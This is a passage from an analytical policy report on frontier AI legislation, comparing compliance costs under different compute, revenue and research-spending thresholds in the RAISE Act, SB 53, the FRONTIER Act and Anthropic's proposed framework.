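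In *Why do believers in AI regulation so often oppose targeted AI legislation?*, Salib describes writers who accept that AI could soon kill thousands of people and say they want targeted laws, but oppose actual bills such as New York's RAISE Act. This may be partly because they agree with a bill's supporters about the possible damage but doubt that its duties would prevent much of it. Rinehart's other criticism of the RAISE Act, that it could put compliance ahead of actual safety, is of this kind.

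The cost share becomes relevant once the calculation includes deterrence. If the duties stop a useful project, society loses what the project would have been worth:

loss from deterrence = chance that the duties stop the project × value of the project to society

If a requirement has a 1 percent chance of stopping a project worth $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million, about three times the direct compliance cost. The Cato Institute's objection concerns this expected loss. A low cost share suggests that the chance of stopping a project is small, but not how small, and even a slight chance matters when the project is very valuable.

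### Duties that developers already follow

Claims that compliance is cheap often assume that developers already do much of the required work. If they would do it anyway, the law adds little cost but also little safety. If they would not, the law could add a lot of safety, but the cost is no longer small. A low added cost therefore does not justify the law when the added benefit is low for the same reason.

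The rules overlap with the leading companies' existing practices partly because of how governments wrote them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the growing agreement on frontier AI rules as the product of governments and companies influencing each other. A law modelled on the leading companies' practices will cost those companies little. The positions on SB 53 only partly fit this explanation. According to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025, Anthropic supported the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended. These groups may have expected higher costs for some members or feared stricter laws later. Some groups may also not have had time to respond to the latest amendments, according to the analysis.

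The main reply to the dilemma is that a law stops developers from dropping the work when competition makes it inconvenient. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that market incentives will probably lead developers to spend too little on safety, particularly if they believe the first to succeed will take most of the market. Much of the harm would also fall on other people, and could exceed what the developer can pay in compensation. *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute's campaign against leaving foundation models to voluntary codes, adds that companies can choose which parts of such a code to follow. Hacker goes further and calls self-regulation in this field "inefficient and dangerous".

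A second example shows how much this protection could be worth. Suppose a testing programme costs $2 million a year and prevents $10 million of expected harm, and there is a 20 percent chance that the developer would drop it without a law. A law that reliably keeps the programme going prevents an extra $2 million of expected harm and adds $400,000 of expected testing costs. The law is therefore worthwhile if proving compliance costs less than $1.6 million. A yearly audit, at $300,000 to $1 million, would fall within that limit. If the chance of dropping the programme were only 5 percent, the limit would be $400,000, and many audits would exceed it.

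The value of a binding rule depends heavily on how likely companies are to abandon their voluntary commitments, and the evidence is mixed. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The new version allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. The revision shows that competition can weaken the written terms of a voluntary commitment, but not that OpenAI dropped any particular test. By contrast, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026 and gave up sales by doing so, although no law required it to limit access.

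The dilemma also overlooks how much developers differ in their existing compliance. The Stanford group's scores against the draft AI Act ranged from less than a quarter of the points to at least three quarters. A binding rule adds little cost or benefit for a developer near the top and more of both for one near the bottom, so an average cost share doesn't show which companies the law affects most.

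Disclosure is an exception to the dilemma, because it can be useful even when the developer has already done the work. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues found that the industry had not settled on transparency norms and described "systemic opacity in key areas". Publishing a test's results costs far less than running the test, but gives customers, researchers and regulators evidence they would otherwise lack.

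A law can also make the wrong practice binding. Schuett and colleagues point out that many safety practices are new and that there is not yet a rigorous science of testing for dangerous capabilities. They doubt that mandating specific practices too early would reduce the risks to an acceptable level without restricting useful applications, and warn that detailed rules encourage box-ticking. They recommend first binding developers to broad principles, such as keeping risks at an acceptable level, under close supervision by regulators and outside evaluators, then adding more specific rules as knowledge improves.

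Broad principles leave developers less certain about what the law requires. Schuett and colleagues think frontier companies can cope with this uncertainty because they have millions of customers and are worth billions of dollars. They first argue that developers' incentives and the harm to others justify a rule, then separately use affordability to decide what form it should take.

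## Setting the threshold at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP

If complying with a set of duties costs about 2 percent as much as a 10^26 FLOP training run, the same duties would cost more than twice as much as a 10^24 FLOP run. Legislators therefore have to choose the threshold and the duties together. In the United States, the main federal bill on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP that applies only to large developers.

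### Light and heavy duties

The table below assumes that a developer trains one model a year, just above the threshold, and that training costs $22.5 million per 10^25 FLOP. Light duties are regular reports and a published safety protocol. They cost $420,000 a year, the highest estimate for the first draft of New York's RAISE Act. Heavy duties add deep audits throughout the year, which cost another $5 million. The purchase basis uses The Future Society's budgets, which count the full price of the chips as a cost of one model.

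| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the run | $2.25 million | $22.5 million | $225 million |
| Who is above the threshold | Any developer that can raise a few million dollars | Leading companies and well-funded start-ups, with probably more than 60 models by May 2026 | Developers of the largest models, though most Claude models from 2026 fall below |
| Light duties, share of computing | 19% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
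| Light duties, share of computing plus a $10 million team | 3.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Light duties, purchase basis | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Heavy duties, share of computing | 241% | 24% | 2.4% |
| Heavy duties, share of computing plus a $10 million team | 44% | 17% | 2.3% |
| Heavy duties, purchase basis | 8.3% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

The combined cost of computing and a team comes closest to what a small developer spends on a project. Measured against that total, light duties are cheap at 10^26 FLOP and affordable at 10^25. At 10^24 they cost more than 3 percent of the project, which is a lot for paperwork about a small model. A single report would still be proportionate at 10^24. If it took about 83 hours, the average implied by the Commerce Department's estimate for its 2024 reporting rule, it would cost about $12,500, or 0.1 percent of the project.

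Heavy duties look proportionate at 10^26 FLOP, especially since companies training at that scale usually spend far more on research than on any single run. At 10^25, the same duties would add a sixth to a start-up's budget. They make sense there only for companies whose budgets far exceed the cost of one run, so the law would also need a test of company size.

Compliance costs are a smaller share of the training budget on the purchase basis. Heavy duties at 10^25 FLOP cost 2.1 percent of the budget, and light duties at 10^24 FLOP cost less than 1 percent. A legislator who relied on these figures could set a threshold too low for start-ups that rent their chips. The Future Society used this basis when it called for stricter duties at 10^24 FLOP.

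### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June 2026. It would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. Those with more than $500 million would count as large, as in the state laws. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, licensed private auditors would review whether companies follow their own safety frameworks and whether their safeguards are adequate. Roll Call reported penalties of up to $1 million a day.

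In July the two representatives introduced a shorter bill devoted to frontier AI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the draft's revenue tests with three tiers. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The size tests cover the previous 36 months.

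| Tier | Size test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | A report with each new or substantially modified model, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration fee, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation, which reports at least every six months |

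A company that only just qualifies as large spends an average of $333 million a year on AI development. Light duties and a $1 million audit would cost it $1.42 million, or 0.4 percent of that spending. A company that only just qualifies as very large spends $3.3 billion a year and would pay about $6.4 million, or 0.2 percent, if the continuing assessment cost $5 million. The share stays low in both tiers because the duties grow with the company.

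The compliance cost is larger relative to revenue. A company with the minimum revenue of $50 million over three years earns about $17 million a year, so $1.42 million is 8.5 percent of its annual revenue. It would have to pay with investors' money, but those investors must also have agreed to fund $1 billion of development.

The bill's definition of development spending covers amounts paid for training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether the company's accounts expense them immediately or spread them over several years. This is closer to the purchase basis than to the amortised one, so a company that buys a cluster of chips may reach the large tier sooner than one that rents. Spending on safety tests counts towards the threshold, whereas Casper and colleagues would exempt it.

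The largest possible cost in the bill comes from the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No audit estimate includes it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. If a new model would have added 10 percent to the revenue of a company as large as Anthropic, a 45-day suspension would cost the company about $850 million in sales. The power targets a small number of dangerous models, so it adds little to the expected cost of an ordinary release.

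The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's office says this provision targets the California, New York and Illinois laws.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill in Congress that also set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The bill would have made developers hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The Secretary of Energy could have proposed a new definition, but it would have taken effect only if Congress approved it.

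Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The official would review them at least every two years, considering improvements in algorithms and chips, inflation and the effect on companies. Raising the thresholds protects small developers as computing gets cheaper. However, better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and lowering the thresholds in response would require a new act of Congress.

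### The dispute between Anthropic and Sacks

When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point" and warned that some powerful models might not be covered. In June 2026 the company proposed a lower threshold. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation.

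Anthropic had earlier suggested a revenue test of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The June framework therefore uses a lower compute threshold than the state laws but exempts companies that the earlier revenue test would have covered.

Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, hire an independent evaluator to review their claims, and maintain a security programme. If the evaluator reviewed both reports each year at $1 million apiece, the reviews and light duties together would cost $2.42 million, not including security. That is 11 percent of the computing cost of a run at 10^25 FLOP, but only 0.5 percent of $500 million in revenue, or 0.2 percent of $1 billion in research spending.

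In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The next day, David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, wrote on X that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, Sacks added that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, and that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily, EconoTimes reported.

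Sacks is right that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller budget. Complying with light duties costs 1.9 percent of the computing budget for a run of 10^25 FLOP and 0.02 percent for a run of 10^27. A start-up can also afford the $22.5 million of computing needed to cross the lower threshold, and that price is falling.

The size test in the June framework answers most of this objection. A start-up that spends $22.5 million on computing and $10 million on staff has spent about 3 percent of the $1 billion limit. It would be exempt until it reached that limit or earned $500 million a year from AI. At that revenue, complying with even heavy duties would cost only 1.1 percent of what it earned.

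The spokesperson's statement suggests that the October draft keeps the size test, but this is unclear. If the draft drops the test, Sacks would be right about start-ups that train their own large models. "Most of Silicon Valley" would still be an exaggeration, because many start-ups build on other companies' models. Kumar and Manning also forecast that no more than 306 models worldwide will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the draft keeps the test, more companies would qualify as the AI industry grew, but only after they had become large businesses.

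Anthropic's December disclosure seems to weaken the claim that 10^25 FLOP is far below the frontier. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not cover most of the company's 2026 models.

Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a fair answer to the claim that regulation ruins an industry, but it doesn't address Sacks's later point that the same rule can suit large companies and hurt small ones.

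AI safety advocates criticised the October draft for being too weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue the order directly. The draft also lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This could push the price of an audit below the $300,000 estimated earlier and make compliance look more proportionate, but it could also remove much of the reason to require compliance.

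In its own June framework, Anthropic had warned against this kind of "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws.

### The step at the boundary

A single compute threshold creates a jump in compliance costs. Suppose a law applies heavy duties to every model above 10^25 FLOP. A developer that stops at exactly 10^25 FLOP pays $22.5 million for computing and nothing for compliance. If it runs one more operation, its computing bill barely changes, but it must also pay $5.42 million for compliance.

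Now suppose that every extra dollar of computing earns the developer $1.20. Crossing the threshold is worthwhile only if the profit on the extra computing exceeds the compliance bill:

0.20 × extra computing cost > $5.42 million

The developer has to spend at least $27.1 million more on computing, which brings the run to about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP would do better to stop at the threshold. The table shows the smallest run worth making above each threshold under the same assumptions.

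| Threshold | Light duties | Heavy duties |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.01 × 10^26 | 1.12 × 10^26 |

Heavy duties at 10^24 FLOP would discourage runs up to 13 times the size of the threshold, but at 10^26 they would affect only developers planning to exceed the threshold by less than 12 percent. These ranges depend on the assumed return. If each extra dollar earned $1.50, the affected range at 10^25 would end at about 1.5 × 10^25 instead of 2.2 × 10^25.

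The jump in compliance costs is smaller for a company that already has a model above the threshold than for a new entrant, which still has to pay for a framework and registration. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls audits and evaluations before release a "tollbooth" for a start-up entering the frontier tier. Khan was commenting on OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. In it, OpenAI promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups, but Khan points out that the blueprint doesn't define the threshold or specify who pays for compliance.

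The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduce the cost of crossing the compute threshold. A start-up that crosses 10^26 FLOP must publish model reports and report incidents, but it doesn't have to pay for an audit until it is large. New obligations still begin at each tier's boundary, although $5 million is a small amount for a company with billions in revenue.

Developers might also keep the counted compute low without giving up much capability. They could shift spending from the main training run to fine-tuning, or to inference, the computing a model uses when it answers questions. Legislators have several ways to limit this:

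- **Later training.** The FRONTIER Act, the June draft and the state laws all add fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total.
- **Data and helper models.** Casper and colleagues' broad count would include these.
- **Related companies.** The size tests in the federal bills and state laws include affiliates, so dividing a business between subsidiaries doesn't help.
- **Capability.** A test of what the finished model can do would cover gains from inference, which the compute totals leave out.

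A compute threshold that counts fine-tuning together with the original training run can cover companies that never did a large run themselves. The FRONTIER Act adds the original run to any fine-tuning a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model trained above 10^26 FLOP could therefore arguably become a frontier developer. It would have to file model and incident reports but would not need an audit. The EU rules are clearer, since they limit such a company's duties to its own modification.

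### Training cost, revenue and research spending

A law can protect small companies by adding a financial test to the compute threshold. The three common tests measure the cost of the training run, the developer's revenue and its yearly research spending.

A training-cost test directly limits compliance costs as a share of the training budget. California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act both included such a test, set at more than $100 million in computing costs. At that minimum, light duties would cost at most 0.4 percent of the computing cost and heavy duties at most 5.4 percent. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million today, so the test would exempt few models above that threshold. But if computing keeps getting a third cheaper each year, the same run will cost about $100 million in 2028 and less after that. The law would then stop covering runs of that size, even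 if better algorithms had made the resulting models more dangerous.

New York replaced this test with the $500 million revenue test when it amended the RAISE Act. Revenue is easier to verify because companies already report it in their accounts, and a revenue test exempts start-ups with few customers. While debating SB 53, California's legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted more companies from the fuller duties.

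A revenue test misses a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. It can also catch a large company with a small AI project, unless the law counts only revenue from AI, as Anthropic proposes.

A research-spending test covers the laboratory and exempts most start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said this approach avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. But research spending is harder to check than revenue, because a company has some freedom to decide which salaries and computing bills count as research.

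How a law combines the tests matters as much as the amounts. The FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet both the revenue and spending tests for its large tier, while Anthropic requires either. The table applies four sets of rules to five invented companies, assuming that each sells its model in Europe and that its finances stay the same for three years.

| Company | EU systemic-risk duties | State laws, fuller duties | FRONTIER Act, large tier or above | Anthropic's framework |
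|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million revenue, $60 million research a year | Yes | No | No | No |
| Laboratory with no product: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue, $2 billion research a year | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Efficient leader: 8 × 10^25 FLOP, $3 billion AI revenue, $2 billion research a year | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Conglomerate: 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, $50 billion revenue but $100 million from AI, $300 million AI research a year | Yes | Yes | No | No |
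| Leading developer: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $30 billion AI revenue, $15 billion research a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A laboratory with no product would sell nothing in Europe until release, so its European duties would matter only from around then. The FRONTIER Act's framework and audit requirements would not apply to it because it has no revenue, even though it spends six times the minimum over three years. None of the American duties in the table apply to the efficient leader. Anthropic's test covers both the laboratory and the efficient leader and exempts the start-up, but it does not cover the conglomerate, which has trained a larger model than the efficient leader.

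A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment would regulate companies instead of models. A regulator would then look at a company's whole operation, including experiments and internal models, and a developer would gain nothing by keeping one run below a threshold. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach by basing its heavier duties on company size, but a company must still have trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 FLOP before any of those duties apply. Regulating companies also has drawbacks, because a small company with a dangerous model would escape regulation and a large company might have to document harmless models.

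### Compute as a proxy for risk

All these calculations concern whether a developer can afford the duties, but an affordable law can still apply them to the wrong models. Better training data, or a design that uses only part of the network for each word, can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation, which passes on many of the larger model's abilities with a fraction of the compute. Conversely, a model trained with a great deal of compute may have no dangerous abilities.

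In comments on the draft of California's expert report, LawAI defended compute as an "excellent initial filter" and recommended combining it with exemptions, tiers and capability tests. It also advised policymakers to ask how well a definition tracks risk, resists circumvention, adapts to change and gives developers clarity, which is the criterion compute meets best.

A filter can save a lot of money if few of the models above the threshold are dangerous. Suppose ten developers each train one model just above 10^25 FLOP, and one of the models is dangerous. Heavy duties for all ten would cost $54 million a year. Regulators could instead apply light duties to all ten, have each model tested at The Future Society's price of about $520,000, and require deep audits only for the dangerous one. That would cost about $14 million if the tests identify the right model.

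But a threshold used as a filter misses any dangerous model below it, because nobody tests that model. This is a reason to set a low threshold when the duties are light, though a low threshold would be much harder to justify if the duties were heavy. If developers paid $420,000 once for each of the 306 models in the upper forecast for 2028, the total would be $129 million, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic alone spends on research in a year at its current rate.

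Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense, because the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall. A law based on capability would follow risk more closely, but a developer might not know before training whether it was covered. Regulators would also have to agree on the tests. Khan points out that no agreed methods exist yet for evaluating loss of control, or even dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
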